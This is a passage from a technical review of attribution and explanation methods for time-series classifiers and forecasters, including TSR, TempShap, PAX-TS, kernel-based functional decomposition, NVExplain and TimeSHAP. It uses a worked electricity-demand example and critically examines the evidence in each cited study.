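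Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *What about the Latent Space?*, tested for this problem in classifiers that read a single variable. They ran ten experiments on artificial series built from sine waves. In four, the class depended on whether the series contained a short distinctive shape, at either a fixed or a random position. In the other six, it depended on a property of the whole wave, with two experiments each for frequency, phase (how far the wave is shifted in time) and amplitude. They trained six versions of three kinds of network and applied integrated gradients, LIME, Kernel SHAP and DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation at a baseline.

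The maps were not interpretable when the evidence was a property of the wave, even though the networks had generally learned the task. In *What about the Latent Space?*, accuracy was 91% to 97% for frequency and 92% to 100% for amplitude, compared with 62% to 93% for the short shapes, which are the easiest case for a heatmap. So the networks were often most accurate where their maps were least readable. Phase was an exception for both versions of the ordinary LSTM, which were right only about half the time, no better than guessing, so their phase maps are of little use for judging the explanation methods.

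Schröder and colleagues found the same difficulty in vibration data from machine bearings. They recommend comparing several kinds of method, then trying counterfactuals (similar series that the network puts in a different class) if the maps are still unreadable. If an engineer already suspects that frequency matters, they suggest computing frequency features first and training the network on those.

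An attribution method can also score the waves that make up a series, instead of its time steps, without retraining the network. A Fourier transform rewrites the series as a sum of waves, and its inverse restores the series exactly. Placing the inverse in front of the network lets the method score the waves while the network's output stays the same. *Explanation Space* (2024) shows an example from FordA, a standard classification dataset, in which a few frequencies dominate the explanation while the map over time is complicated. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) extends the approach to other transforms. The user still has to choose the right transform, because a frequency map would not help with the trend in the forecasting example. Almost all of this evidence concerns classifiers.

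### The right hour but the wrong variable

When a time series has several variables, an explanation method has to find both when the evidence occurs and which variable contains it. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested these two abilities separately on classifiers.

Each artificial series had 50 variables and 50 time steps, or 2,500 cells. The researchers started with one of seven kinds of random series and chose a set of cells, often a rectangular box, to carry the signal. They added 1 to those cells for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. In some datasets the box stayed in the middle, and in others it moved from series to series or covered only a few variables or time steps. Combining ten such layouts with the seven kinds of random series gave 70 datasets. Because the researchers had placed the signal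 themselves, they knew which cells were informative.

They trained four networks: an LSTM, an LSTM with added attention, a transformer and a temporal convolutional network, which slides filters along the time axis. They reported results only for networks with an accuracy above 95%, and compared ten attribution methods with random scores. To check whether a network relied on the highest-scoring cells, they replaced those cells with values from the distribution that had generated the data. This mostly avoids giving the network unrealistic inputs, but it's only possible with artificial data, where that distribution is known.

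The methods usually found the right time steps, but within those steps they gave high scores to nearly all the variables, informative or not. No method was clearly better than the others, and the choice of network affected the results more than the choice of method. For the LSTM, no method did noticeably better than random scores.

Another experiment used images of handwritten digits, with one side of the image treated as time. When Ismail and colleagues fed the pixels to the temporal convolutional network as a single series of 784 steps, the maps were readable. With two series of 392 steps, or 28 series of 28 steps, the maps were much harder to read. They conclude that the methods fail to separate time from variables, and leave the mathematical reason as an open question.

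Another possible explanation is that some of the networks do respond to uninformative variables. The known answers mark where the researchers put the signal, which may differ from what each network learned to use. A network can exceed 95% accuracy while still giving some weight to noise, especially when the signal covers hundreds of cells and is easy to find, and a faithful map of that network would highlight the noise too. The large differences between networks are consistent with this explanation.

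In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) generated three datasets by the same method and found that a linear classifier that ignores the order of the time steps did particularly well on them. They concluded that such data are unsuitable for time-series analysis. The benchmark is still good evidence that maps can point to the wrong variable, but poor evidence of how often this happens with real series.

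### Gradients that fade over early steps

A year before the benchmark, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, had found a reason for the LSTM's poor maps. Recurrent networks such as LSTMs carry a summary, h, from each time step to the next. The gradient for a reading at step t therefore contains one factor for every later step up to the last one, T:

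∂output/∂xₜ = ∂output/∂h_T × (∂h_T/∂h_{T−1}) × … × (∂h_{t+1}/∂hₜ) × ∂hₜ/∂xₜ

In an LSTM, each factor in the middle is mainly a product of numbers between 0 and 1, including the forget gate, which controls how much of its memory the network keeps. If every step retained 90% of the gradient, about 4% would reach a reading 30 steps before the end, and less than 0.1% would reach a reading 70 steps before the end.

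To test this, they made series of 100 steps with all the signal between steps 30 and 70. An LSTM classified 98.6% of them correctly, so it must have used those steps. Yet the similarity between its gradient map and the data, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.000. They then changed the network so that each step could draw directly on earlier readings, which gives the gradient a shorter path. The similarity rose to 0.124. This is still low, but the measure compares the map with all the readings, including noise, so even an ideal map would fall well short of 1. (When the signal came in the first 30 steps, the LSTM was right only 53% of the time, so its map there shows a failure to learn and not a failure of the gradient.)

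Stronger evidence came from brain scans, which the networks used to identify the task a person was performing. Removing the 10% of readings ranked highest by the LSTM's own map reduced its accuracy by 2%, while removing those ranked highest by the modified network's map reduced the same LSTM's accuracy by 6%. The LSTM was therefore relying on activity that its own gradient-based map did not rank highly. In another test, more than 70% of the LSTM's top-ranked readings came from a rest period at the end of the scans, even though that period carried no information about the task.

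Schröder and colleagues later saw the same fading in recurrent networks and found the modified LSTM consistently reliable. Other kinds of networks have shorter paths from early readings to the output. In *WinTSR*, the maps for a transformer that forecasts electricity use and road traffic are bright at both the latest hour and the same hour a day earlier. So if a recurrent forecaster's map is dark for earlier hours, it's worth altering the readings from those hours before concluding that they don't matter.

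### Scoring time first, then variables

Since the methods in the benchmark were better at finding times than variables, Ismail and colleagues proposed to separate the two tasks. Their procedure, temporal saliency rescaling (TSR), works on top of any attribution method:

1. Set all the variables at one time step to zero, compute the attribution map again, and add up how much its scores have changed. This is the time score. Repeat for every step.
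2. At each step whose time score is above a threshold, do the same with one variable at a time to get the variable scores.
3. Multiply the time score by the variable score to get the final score of each cell.

Rescaling raised the average precision of plain gradients from 0.328 to 0.381 on the dataset with a fixed box in the middle, and from 0.229 to 0.326 on the one with a moving box. Precision here means the share of the high scores that falls on informative cells. These cells make up more than 35% of the series in the full-sized versions of the datasets, so random scores should have a precision of roughly 0.35. If the figures are for those versions, plain gradients did no better than random scores, and rescaling brought them only to about that level.

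Because the final scores are products of absolute changes, they have no sign and no longer add up to the forecast. The procedure also needs many extra maps to produce one. With L time steps, C variables and a threshold that excludes a share α of the steps, it needs L + L(1 − α)C extra maps, which is 1,175 for 50 steps, 50 variables and an α of 0.55. A variant that scores each variable once over the whole series needs only L + C maps, or 100.

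*WinTSR* later tested the procedure on real forecasting models, with 96 past hours, 24 forecast steps and five variables. TSR combined with integrated gradients ranked fourth of 11 methods on the electricity dataset and third on the traffic dataset. Feature ablation, which replaces one value at a time, ranked second on both. With one of the transformers, TSR took 1,002 minutes, while feature ablation took 5.2.

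WinTSR keeps TSR's idea of multiplying a time score by a variable score, but it measures the change in the forecast instead of the change in a whole map. It did better than TSR, taking 6.3 minutes and ranking first on both datasets. However, its developers ran the comparison themselves, and they masked the series with random values, so the altered series were probably off-manifold. Four of the five variables were also calendar labels, such as the hour and the month, which makes this a weak test of the problem TSR was meant to solve, telling apart many measured variables at the same moment.

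### SHAP against a purpose-built method

If general methods confuse variables, a method designed for several variables might do better. Serramazza and colleagues compared SHAP with one such method, dCAM, on classifiers. dCAM feeds a convolutional network the same series with its variables in many orders and examines how the network's internal activity changes as each variable changes position. For SHAP, they joined the variables end to end into one series, split it into ten segments per variable, and gave each segment one score.

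One real dataset recorded jumps with a three-axis accelerometer, and the other tracked eight body coordinates during a shoulder press. SHAP gave better explanations than dCAM when a correct classification needed several variables, as in the shoulder press, but it took more computing time. However, they explained different classifiers, because dCAM only works with certain networks and the SHAP software only accepted single series. Part of SHAP's advantage could therefore come from the classifier, or from scoring segments instead of single readings.

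Other comparisons disagree about SHAP. *Interpretable Time Series Clustering Using Local Explanations* (Ozyegen, Prayogo and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies in which SHAP did best among methods that alter inputs, and one in which it worked well with every model while LRP and DeepLift suited only some. Ismail and colleagues found no clear winner. In *WinTSR*'s test on forecasters, GradientSHAP, a version that estimates the scores from gradients, ranked eighth for electricity and sixth for traffic, well behind simple ablation. These studies used different approximations, substitutes and units, from single readings to whole segments, so "SHAP" doesn't refer to the same procedure in all of them.

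## Explaining several forecast steps together

The grid operator's question about the warm weather covers both hours of the forecast, so an answer has to combine scores across forecast steps as well as lags. There are at least three ways to add them up, and they disagree about temperature:

| How to add the scores | Demand readings | Temperature readings |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all signs | 14 | 0 |
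| Keep signs within each hour, drop them across hours | 14 | 2 |
| Drop all signs | 14 | 12 |

Adding the scores with their signs explains the total. The two forecasts add up to 214 megawatts, 14 more than at the baseline, and the demand readings account for all 14. An operator who buys energy for the two hours as a block can therefore ignore temperature. An operator who schedules power stations hour by hour can't entirely ignore it, because the warmth raised the first forecast by 1 and lowered the second by 1. The 2 is the sum of those two changes, ignoring their signs. The 12 is the sum of the six temperature scores, also ignoring signs, and much of it may come from an arbitrary split of credit between neighbouring lags.

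It is common to drop the signs of attributions before combining them. In *KnowIt*, which describes a toolkit for training and explaining time-series networks, Theunissen, Rabe and colleagues (2026) suggest combining absolute attributions over predictions or time steps to see which variables matter. They also write of the need to "explain the explanations". Absolute sums are useful for ranking variables, but they don't show whether a variable raised or lowered the forecast, and they no longer add up to it.

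Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, tested whether a ranking should keep the signs of the scores. They computed Shapley values for every variable and lag at each of 24 forecast steps, using the negative squared error of the forecast as the payoff. A positive score therefore means that a reading made the forecast more accurate, not higher. The calculation needs the actual outcome, so it can explain an error afterwards but cannot explain a forecast when the network issues it.

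For a linear forecaster, their formula reduces to something simple. Let q be an input's ordinary score, e₀ the outcome minus the baseline forecast, and e the outcome minus the actual forecast. Then

error-based score = q × (e₀ + e)

If demand in the first hour turns out to be 109, e₀ is 9 and e is 0, so every score is nine times its value in the original table. Temperature at lag 2 gets −27, even though the forecast was perfect. These signed scores can also be averaged over many forecasts. Ordinary signed scores would cancel to zero, but these don't, because an input gets a positive score whenever it pushes the forecast towards the outcome.

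Zhao and colleagues ran the test with three forecasters (an LSTM, a transformer and a linear model) on three datasets, with three training runs each. They deleted the highest-ranked readings in batches and measured how fast accuracy fell. They compared the results with those from a simpler ranking method that removes one reading at a time.

| Substitute for deleted readings | Signed ranking better | Absolute ranking better |
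|---|---|---|
| Average of the training data | 26 of 27 runs | 16 of 27 runs |
| Estimate from the remaining readings | 11 of 27 runs | 21 of 27 runs |

So which ranking scores better depends on how the test fills in the deleted readings. Deleting in signed order removes the helpful readings first and leaves the harmful ones. Midway through the test on the weather data, this made the forecasts worse than they were with no readings at all, which counts as a success under the test's scoring. Zhao and colleagues do not explain the reversal in the second row. I wouldn't take either row as a reason to prefer one kind of sum in general. The choice should depend on the question, so the operator has to decide whether the total or the hourly pattern matters.

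### One explanation per step, or one for the whole forecast

The simplest way to avoid adding across forecast steps is to explain each one separately. To measure how much an operator would miss by reading only the first step's explanation, Zhao and colleagues ranked the variables by their total importance up to each step and compared each ranking with the one for all 24 steps. On weather data with 14 variables, the ranking settled at step 16 for the LSTM, step 17 for the transformer and step 2 for the linear model. On the electricity-transformer data, the rankings for the transformer model and the linear model were settled from the first step. These figures come from single training runs, but they suggest that the first step can be a poor guide to the rest.

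Raykar, Jati and colleagues (2023), in *TsSHAP*, explain one forecast step at a time, for forecasters that predict a single series. Their method doesn't need access to the forecaster's internals:

1. Run the forecaster on successively longer stretches of the past and record its forecasts.
2. For each time point, compute features that a person can read, such as the latest value, the value a year earlier, a recent average, the day of the week and whether it is a holiday.
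3. Train a second model, made of many decision trees, to reproduce the forecaster's output from these features.
4. Compute Shapley values for the second model with a fast algorithm designed for trees.

The scores therefore go to features like "sales 52 weeks ago" or "discount". Features can also represent trends and averages, whose effects are split across many scores when each lag is scored separately. Besides local and global explanations, Raykar and colleagues offer a "semi-local" one, which covers an interval such as the next four weeks. It can be used to explain, for example, why the sales forecast for the coming month is so high.

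They tested the method on five datasets and six forecasters, ranging from one that repeats the last value to boosted trees. None was a deep network, although they expect the method to work for those too. Explanations of simple forecasters can be checked because the right answer is known. For a forecaster that repeats the value from 52 weeks earlier, the explanation correctly identified that value. The second model's errors grew as the forecasters became more complex, which suggests it may be less accurate for deep networks.

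Their measure of faithfulness is weak because, for a single forecast, it mostly shows whether the second model tracks the forecaster. It perturbs the series and correlates the change in the forecast with the change in the *sum* of the scores. Shapley values add up to the second model's output however the credit is divided, so exchanging the scores of "discount" and "day of the week" would leave the measure unchanged. The highest average correlation, for a moving-average forecaster, was 0.654 for local explanations and 0.658 for semi-local ones. Covering an interval didn't make the explanations simpler either, measured by how widely the scores are spread over the features.

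Another problem is that the second model learns to predict only the next step and forecasts later steps by feeding its own predictions back in as inputs. At step 2, its "latest value" feature is therefore its own forecast for step 1, so the explanation can give credit to a value that was never observed. A direct forecaster may also use the same reading in opposite ways at different steps, as the demand model does with the latest temperature, and a model trained only on the first step may not reproduce that.

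Another option is to summarise the forecast first and explain the summary. *ShapTime* (2023) uses periods of the past as players and, according to *PAX-TS* (Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou, 2025), the mean of the forecast as the payoff. In the demand example, the mean forecast is 107, which is 7 above the baseline. The scores are 4.5 for lag 1, 1 for lag 2 and 1.5 for lag 3. This gives three scores instead of twelve, but each score combines the effects of temperature and demand, and the latest temperature's opposite effects on the two forecast hours cancel.

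Explaining the mean forecast gives the same result as explaining each step and averaging the signed scores, because Shapley values are linear in the payoff. This doesn't hold for every summary. Scores for the highest forecast, for example, can't generally be calculated from the scores for each step, because which step is highest may depend on which inputs are present. In the demand example, the first hour's forecast is always at least as high as the second's, so the peak has the same scores as the first hour. With each variable as one player, demand contributes 8 to the peak and temperature contributes 1, although temperature contributes nothing to the mean.

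Using a few long periods instead of many single lags keeps the exact calculation feasible. Zhang's (2024) thesis on the same method, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Time Series Forecasting*, calls its way of reducing the computation "super-time". *ShapTime* also uses the scores to improve forecasters on five datasets, and reports average gains of 18% for boosted trees, 20% for recurrent networks and 35% for recurrent networks that read the series in both directions. This is an unusually practical test, and it suggests the scores contain useful information. But a better forecast after retraining doesn't show that the scores correctly described the original network.

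### From variables down to single time steps

Kreuzer and colleagues argue that users ask about particular features of a forecast, such as why it is so low at 15:00 or how to increase its trend. PAX-TS lets the user choose the property to explain. It raises or lowers one part of the input slightly, runs the forecaster again, and computes

change ratio = (property of new forecast − property of original forecast) / distance between new and original input

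The property can be the forecast's value at one step, or its maximum, minimum, mean, variance or trend. In the experiments, the method raised and lowered a reading by 1%, 5% and 10%. It also changes the readings up to two steps away by smaller amounts, to avoid a sudden spike. It then reverses the sign of the ratios for downward changes and averages all the ratios.

The user can then look at three levels of detail. For a forecaster with several variables, the coarsest is a graph of how strongly each variable's past affects each variable's forecast. Each arrow summarizes a heatmap of input steps against forecast steps. The finest level shows how each input step affects one chosen property. In the electricity transformer dataset, with 7 variables, 20 lags and 20 forecast steps, the graph reduces 19,600 ratios to 49. It averages their absolute values, so a variable with opposite effects at different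 steps still shows up. For one transformer network, the sixth variable affected the forecasts of two others more strongly than their own histories did. The heatmap for one of these arrows showed both positive and negative effects, which the graph can't show.

Kreuzer and colleagues applied the method to seven forecasters, including one that just repeats the last value, on ten datasets. They sorted the heatmaps by eye into six patterns and compared the forecasters' errors with those of the simple rule, which has an error of 1:

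| Pattern in the heatmap | Number of cases | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Separate regions of positive and negative effects | 5 | 0.29 |
| Diagonals across the whole input | 12 | 0.42 |
| Diagonals over the last season only | 6 | 0.46 |
| Other | 5 | 0.71 |
| Only the last time step matters | 24 | 0.96 |
| Effects almost all positive or all negative | 8 | 0.97 |

A diagonal means that each forecast step depends on the reading a fixed time before it, usually one season. On monthly rainfall, the most accurate network had diagonals twelve months apart, while a much less accurate one relied almost entirely on the latest month. This comparison is fair because the data are the same. The averages in the table are harder to interpret because they mix datasets. On exchange rates, for instance, no network did considerably better than repeating the last value, so a network that relies on that value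 may have learned the right pattern, and its high relative error reflects the data.

The method is fast. With 20 input steps and six sizes of change, it needs about 120 runs of the forecaster for scores at every step, while exact Shapley values would need over a million. However, it measures sensitivity to small changes, much like a gradient, so the ratios don't divide up the difference between a forecast and a baseline. It also changes one place at a time, which can understate inputs that duplicate each other. Zhao and colleagues made two variables that were nearly copies of one signal and found that removing them one at a time captured only half of the pair's joint value, because the remaining copy still carried the signal.

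A smaller problem is that Kreuzer and colleagues define their formula for the changes for positive series, with each change proportional to the reading, but rescale their data to an average of zero. If they altered the series after rescaling, readings near the average would hardly change, and neighbouring readings of opposite sign would shift in unintended ways.

### Effects as functions of time

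All the methods so far treat forecast steps as separate outputs or merge them by a fixed rule. *A Hilbert-Valued Functional Decomposition Framework for Explaining Time-Dependent Outputs* (Langbein, Koenen and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the whole forecast as one curve and gives each input an effect that is also a curve. A Hilbert space is a space of vectors or functions with a notion of length and angle, so curves can be added, scaled and compared in it. In the demand example, the effect of temperature at lag 1 is the curve (+3, −3), and the effect at lag 3 is (+1, +1).

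The framework defines three kinds of effect. An input's pure effect is the change it makes when it is the only input present, its full effect is the change when only that input is removed, and its partial effect is its Shapley value. The payoff, which is the quantity being explained, can be the forecast, its error or its variance.

The new part is a kernel, K(h, s), a table of weights that determines how much the effect at forecast step s counts towards the explanation of step h. If φ(s) is the input's original score at step s, its new score at step h is

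φ_K(h) = Σ over steps s of K(h, s) × φ(s)

A single value of this curve is a time-specific explanation, the whole curve is a time-resolved explanation, and the sum over all steps is a time-aggregated explanation. The identity kernel leaves the scores unchanged because each step counts only towards itself. Langbein and colleagues show that TsSHAP, ShapTime and PAX-TS correspond to this case.

If each hour instead takes two thirds of its explanation from itself and one third from the other hour, temperature at lag 1 changes from (+3, −3) to (+1, −1), while temperature at lag 3 stays at (+1, +1). The scores for the first hour now add up to 7.67 instead of 9. The departure from the baseline would also be 7.67 if the forecast were smoothed in the same way. The explanation is therefore accurate only for the smoothed forecast, and an operator who needs to know about the first hour in particular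 shouldn't use it.

#### When the ranking survives

Adding the new scores over all steps gives a weighted sum of the original ones:

Σ over h of φ_K(h) = Σ over s of w(s) × φ(s), where w(s) = Σ over h of K(h, s)

Langbein and colleagues use this to prove when the choice of kernel can't change a ranking. If one input's pure effect on the forecast is at least as large as another's at every step, it also ranks at least as high after aggregation with any kernel that has no negative weights. For Shapley values, they require the first input to contribute at least as much as the second when added to any set of the other inputs. This is stricter than necessary. The aggregated Shapley value is the same weighted sum of the values at each step, so it is enough for the first input's Shapley value to be at least as large as the second's at every step.

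The latest demand reading, with scores of +6 and +3, meets the condition against every other input in the example. The two temperature readings do not meet it against each other, because lag 1 is ahead in the first hour and behind in the second:

| Weights on the two hours | Temperature, lag 1 (+3, −3) | Temperature, lag 3 (+1, +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 2.4 | 1 |

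Lag 3 ranks above lag 1 when the hours are weighted equally, but lag 1 ranks higher once the first hour's weight exceeds two thirds. Any single ranking for a forecast like this therefore depends on a decision about how much each hour matters, even if the ranking comes from a simple average.

The theorem covers explanations of the forecast itself, but not explanations of error or variance, which involve squares. In an artificial model of a biomarker in intensive care, three kernels gave the same ranking when the payoff was the prediction, but one of them swapped the second and third inputs when the payoff was error or variance.

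#### Effects that appear before their cause

A kernel can also show an effect at a time when the model has none. In another artificial example from Langbein and colleagues, a short pulse in a market begins after half an hour. A Gaussian kernel spreads effects equally forwards and backwards in time, so it wrongly attributed earlier prices to the pulse. A causal kernel, which sets K(h, s) to zero whenever s is later than h, removed this error. A periodic kernel correctly showed the daily effect of a drug taken every morning, but made a one-off event appear to recur daily.

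They conclude that the analyst should choose the kernel to suit the question and what is known about the process, and that different inputs may need different kernels. This is sensible, but the analyst then decides part of the explanation before looking at the model, as the first of their two applications to real data shows.

For this application, the researchers trained a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) to predict how volatile an American stock-market fund would be in each of the 78 five-minute intervals of a trading day. Its six inputs were available before the market opened and included the previous day's VIX, an index of expected volatility, and a yes-or-no indicator for scheduled economic announcements. After they subtracted the usual daily pattern, the forest explained 12% of the remaining variance on later days.

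Langbein and colleagues examined 13 July 2022, when the Federal Reserve published its Beige Book, a report on economic conditions, at 14:00. With the identity kernel, the effect of the announcement indicator was a spike at 14:00. With a causal kernel that fades over about 40 minutes, a gradual decline followed the spike, which they call economically meaningful. But the identity kernel shows what the forest predicts, and by their own account it doesn't show the decline. The decline comes from the causal kernel, whose decay rate they chose to match published findings on how long such shocks last, so it may be true of markets without being something this model learned.

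The attribution to the Beige Book is doubtful too. The paper defines the indicator as marking meetings of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, consumer-price releases and jobs reports, but not the Beige Book. It marks this date because consumer-price figures came out that morning, before the market opened. The Federal Reserve normally announces its rate decisions at 14:00, so the forest probably learned the spike from rate-decision days and applied it to this one. The more detailed finding, that the indicator and the VIX overlapped before 14:00 and reinforced each other afterwards, probably has the same origin, although the smoother curve made the Beige Book explanation more convincing.

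The second application compares electricity use in one French household with national demand in Great Britain. The payoff is the variance of the predictions, so the scores show which inputs make demand hard to predict and at what time of day. The previous day's average use mattered most for the household, while the month and season mattered most for the country. The kernel is the correlation between demand at different times of day. For the household, it merged sharp morning and evening peaks into a broad rise, and for the country, it made the curves almost flat.

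Langbein and colleagues infer that operators should plan reserves for peak periods in the household case and for whole days in the national one. The flat curves only weakly support this. National demand is highly correlated across the whole day, so the weights are nearly equal and would flatten any curve to roughly its average. The correlations themselves are evidence that demand at different hours tends to rise and fall together, but the smoothed explanation adds little to them.

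The models in both applications were random forests with six or seven inputs per day, such as the month or the previous day's average. None took a series of past values as input. Langbein and colleagues leave time-dependent inputs to future work, so the framework organises the H forecast steps but doesn't yet handle the L lags, which is a serious gap for deep forecasters.

### A map from the network's internal states

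Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, deal with lags and forecast steps together. Instead of altering inputs, they look at how the network's internal summary of the series changes as time passes. The network turns each window of readings into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Moving the window forward one step at a time gives a sequence of embeddings Z, the latent trajectory. The size of each move,

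m_τ = ‖Z_{τ+1} − Z_τ‖

is what they call semantic flow. A large value means that the newest reading changed the network's summary a lot.

The method then builds a table of lags against forecast steps. For lag j and forecast step h, the score is

S(j, h) = Σ from a = 0 to j − 1 of m_{t−1−a} × exp(−a / s_h)

Here t is the current window, a is the age of a move (0 for the latest), and s_h is a preset number that grows with the forecast step, so older moves count more at later steps. A softmax then converts each step's scores into positive shares that add up to 1.

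An optional further stage, similar to LIME, makes altered copies of the recent past by rearranging blocks of the series and changing the strength of its frequencies. These copies are more realistic than those made by random replacement. The stage then fits a separate linear formula for each variable and forecast step, with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. It uses the embeddings to measure how close each copy is to the original.

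#### Results

Li and colleagues tested the method on MOMENT, a foundation model for time series, with 512 past steps as input. They explained 72 forecast steps in terms of the latest 128 lags. To measure faithfulness, they replaced the top-ranked lags with the average of the data. A forecast step passed if this changed its forecast by more than a minimum amount, and by clearly more than replacing random or low-ranked lags did. The table shows the percentage of steps that passed, for data on electricity transformers, exchange rates, influenza-like illness and weather.

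| Method | Electricity | Exchange rates | Illness | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 13.9 | 17.3 | 17.0 | 7.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.8 | 83.8 | 76.1 | 48.5 |
| TimeSHAP, a Shapley method for sequences | 99.1 | 67.6 | 44.4 | 64.8 |
| NVExplain, flow only | 99.1 | 88.9 | 67.1 | 96.3 |
| NVExplain with linear formulas | 96.8 | 59.9 | 50.6 | 72.1 |

Semantic flow did best or tied for best on three of the four datasets. It was also faster, taking 15 seconds on the weather data, compared with 133 for TimeSHAP and 259 for integrated gradients. The linear formulas lowered the pass rate on every dataset. Li and colleagues attribute this to nonlinear behaviour that the formulas can't capture, and recommend relying on the flow table when the formulas fit badly.

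#### How much of the map comes from the network?

In the score, only the preset s_h depends on the forecast step h. The moves m are the same for every step, and the formula doesn't use the forecast values. Two networks with the same embeddings would therefore get identical maps even if they turned those embeddings into different forecasts. The map also couldn't show that the latest temperature raises one hour's forecast and lowers the next, because its values have no signs and don't measure effects on particular hours. The maps differ between forecast steps only because the method assumes, often reasonably, that older history matters more for later steps.

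On the weather data, Li and colleagues report a roughness of 0.010 for their map and 0.474 for a fragmented TimeSHAP map, and suggest that smoother maps are easier to read. But a running sum with gradually changing weights, like theirs, produces a smooth map almost regardless of what the network does. They leave it to later studies to test whether people understand smoother maps better.

The formula also seems to contradict the maps. Each additional lag adds a term that can't be negative, so the score can't fall as the lag grows, and the softmax preserves that order. With moves of equal size, s_h equal to 2, four lags and a softmax temperature of 1, the shares are 11%, 21%, 30% and 38% from the newest lag to the oldest. Yet Li and colleagues describe their weather map as concentrated on recent lags. Perhaps the code numbers the lags in the opposite direction, or the printed formula is wrong.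 Someone implementing the method from the paper would get a map that favours older lags.

If the maps do favour recent lags, their test results need to be compared with those of a rule that always ranks the newest lags first, without looking at the network. Such a rule might also pass most of the time. Replacing the latest block of readings with an average removes the current level of the series, which should disturb almost any forecaster. Replacing scattered lags does less damage, because neighbouring lags hold nearly the same information. The comparison didn't include such a rule, so the 96.3% on weather doesn't yet show that the embeddings contributed anything.

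Li and colleagues also suggest checks for when to trust a map, which measure how much the embeddings change when the input changes slightly. These checks didn't predict the results. The electricity data had by far the least stable embeddings but the highest pass rate, while the illness data had stable embeddings but the lowest pass rate.

The flow table is compact, with 128 × 72 = 9,216 shares, because it doesn't separate variables. An operator could learn from it that the last few hours mattered, but not whether temperature or demand was responsible. The linear formulas separate the variables but bring back the large table. The seven variables in the electricity data require 504 formulas with 896 coefficients each, or 451,584 coefficients in total before the penalty removes any. Li and colleagues list combining lags with variables as future work.

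## Grouping inputs into segments and events

Grouping gives one score to a block of readings, such as the last twelve hours of temperature. This can shorten a table of scores while still keeping the variables separate. In a Shapley-type explanation, the block becomes one player, so the method keeps or replaces all its readings together.

Grouping inputs also reduces computation. A coalition is a set of players that are present together. Each player is either in or out, so n players have 2ⁿ coalitions, and computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for all of them. The wind-power network takes 7 variables over 48 hours, or 336 values, which have about 10¹⁰¹ coalitions. Splitting each variable into four twelve-hour blocks gives 28 players and 268 million coalitions. Using one block per variable gives 7 players and 128 coalitions. It also leaves the reader with one score per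 variable and forecast step, which makes 168 scores instead of 8,064.

Grouping inputs saves computation only if it is done before scoring. *ShaTS* (2025) explains anomaly detectors in industrial plants by giving one score to each of 44 sensors and actuators. Its running time stayed nearly constant as the input window grew. When ordinary SHAP was used and the scores were added up for each sensor afterwards, the running time soon exceeded the one-second limit for real-time use.

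### Grouping changes the credit

A group's Shapley value can differ from the sum of its members' values. Suppose a model outputs 1 if inputs a, b and c are all present, and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are added one at a time, the last one changes the output from 0 to 1. Each input is last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets 1/3. If a and b are treated as one input, the pair is last in half of the orders, so it gets 1/2 rather than the 2/3 that a and b get in total when scored separately.

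Owen values divide a group's credit among its members. They average an input's contribution only over the orders in which the members of each group are added consecutively. If the inputs are a, b and c, and a and b form a group, these orders are abc, bac, cab and cba. Input c comes last in two of them, while a and b each come last in one.

| Method | a | b | c | a and b together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
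| Shapley values, three players | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Shapley values, a and b as one player | | | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Owen values | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Grouping makes no difference in a linear model, or in one whose inputs interact only in pairs. It matters when three or more inputs interact across a group's boundary, as they can in a deep network. Whether 1/2 or 2/3 is the better answer depends on what a and b are. If they are two halves of one heartbeat and c is the patient's age, it seems reasonable to count the heartbeat once. A method that splits the heartbeat in two would raise its total credit from 1/2 to 2/3, even though the model is the same.

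### Merging the distant past

Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *TimeSHAP*, explained a recurrent classifier that detects stolen bank accounts for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. It reads a customer's history of logins, transactions and changes to account settings. Their method has three stages:

1. Split the history into an older and a newer part, and compute exact Shapley values for the two parts from their four coalitions. Begin with only the latest event in the newer part, and move the split back one event at a time until the older part's score is smaller than a set tolerance. Then merge the older part into one player.
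2. Score each remaining event, with all its variables as one player. Separately, score each variable, with its whole history as one player.
3. Score individual cells only where a high-scoring event meets a high-scoring variable. The other cells of each high-scoring event form a group, and so do the other cells of each high-scoring variable. The merged past is one more group, and everything left over is the last.

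In the paper's illustration, a sequence of 60 events with 10 variables has 600 cells. After the method merges the first 53 events and identifies two important events and three important variables, only 13 players remain.

On 1,000 histories that the classifier had flagged as fraud, merging reduced the median length from 138.5 events to 14. With a budget of 32,000 coalitions, event scores could be computed exactly for 58% of the histories, up from 10% without merging. The scores also varied less between repeated runs, though still a lot, with the standard deviation falling from 1.71 to 0.98 times the mean.

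The shorter explanations were useful. In one history of 286 events, the method merged the oldest 277, and the current transaction contributed almost nothing. The classifier had reacted to a change of account settings four events earlier, followed by a login and further transactions, a sequence fraud analysts recognise as typical of account theft. The variable scores also showed that the classifier relied heavily on the customer's age, and a later audit found that the false alarm rate differed for older customers.

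The merging rule uses only the older part's total score, so opposite effects can cancel. In the electricity example, the scores for the first forecast hour are +2 for demand and −3 for temperature at lag 2, and 0 and +1 at lag 3. These add up to zero, so TimeSHAP would immediately merge the two lags and attribute all 9 megawatts to the latest hour. For the second forecast hour, the same two lags add up to 5 and the latest hour to 0. A forecasting model may therefore need a different merging point for each forecast step, while a classifier with one output needs only one.

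### Fixed, sliding and adaptive windows

Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues object in *WindowSHAP* that TimeSHAP assumes the earliest steps matter least. The objection is only partly fair, since TimeSHAP checks the score of the older part of the sequence before merging it. But a single important early event prevents TimeSHAP from merging any later events, however unimportant they are. In Bento and colleagues' sample, the longest history shrank only from 2,187 events to 1,130.

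WindowSHAP groups neighbouring steps wherever they are in the series. It has three versions:

- The stationary version cuts each variable's history into windows of equal length and scores each window.
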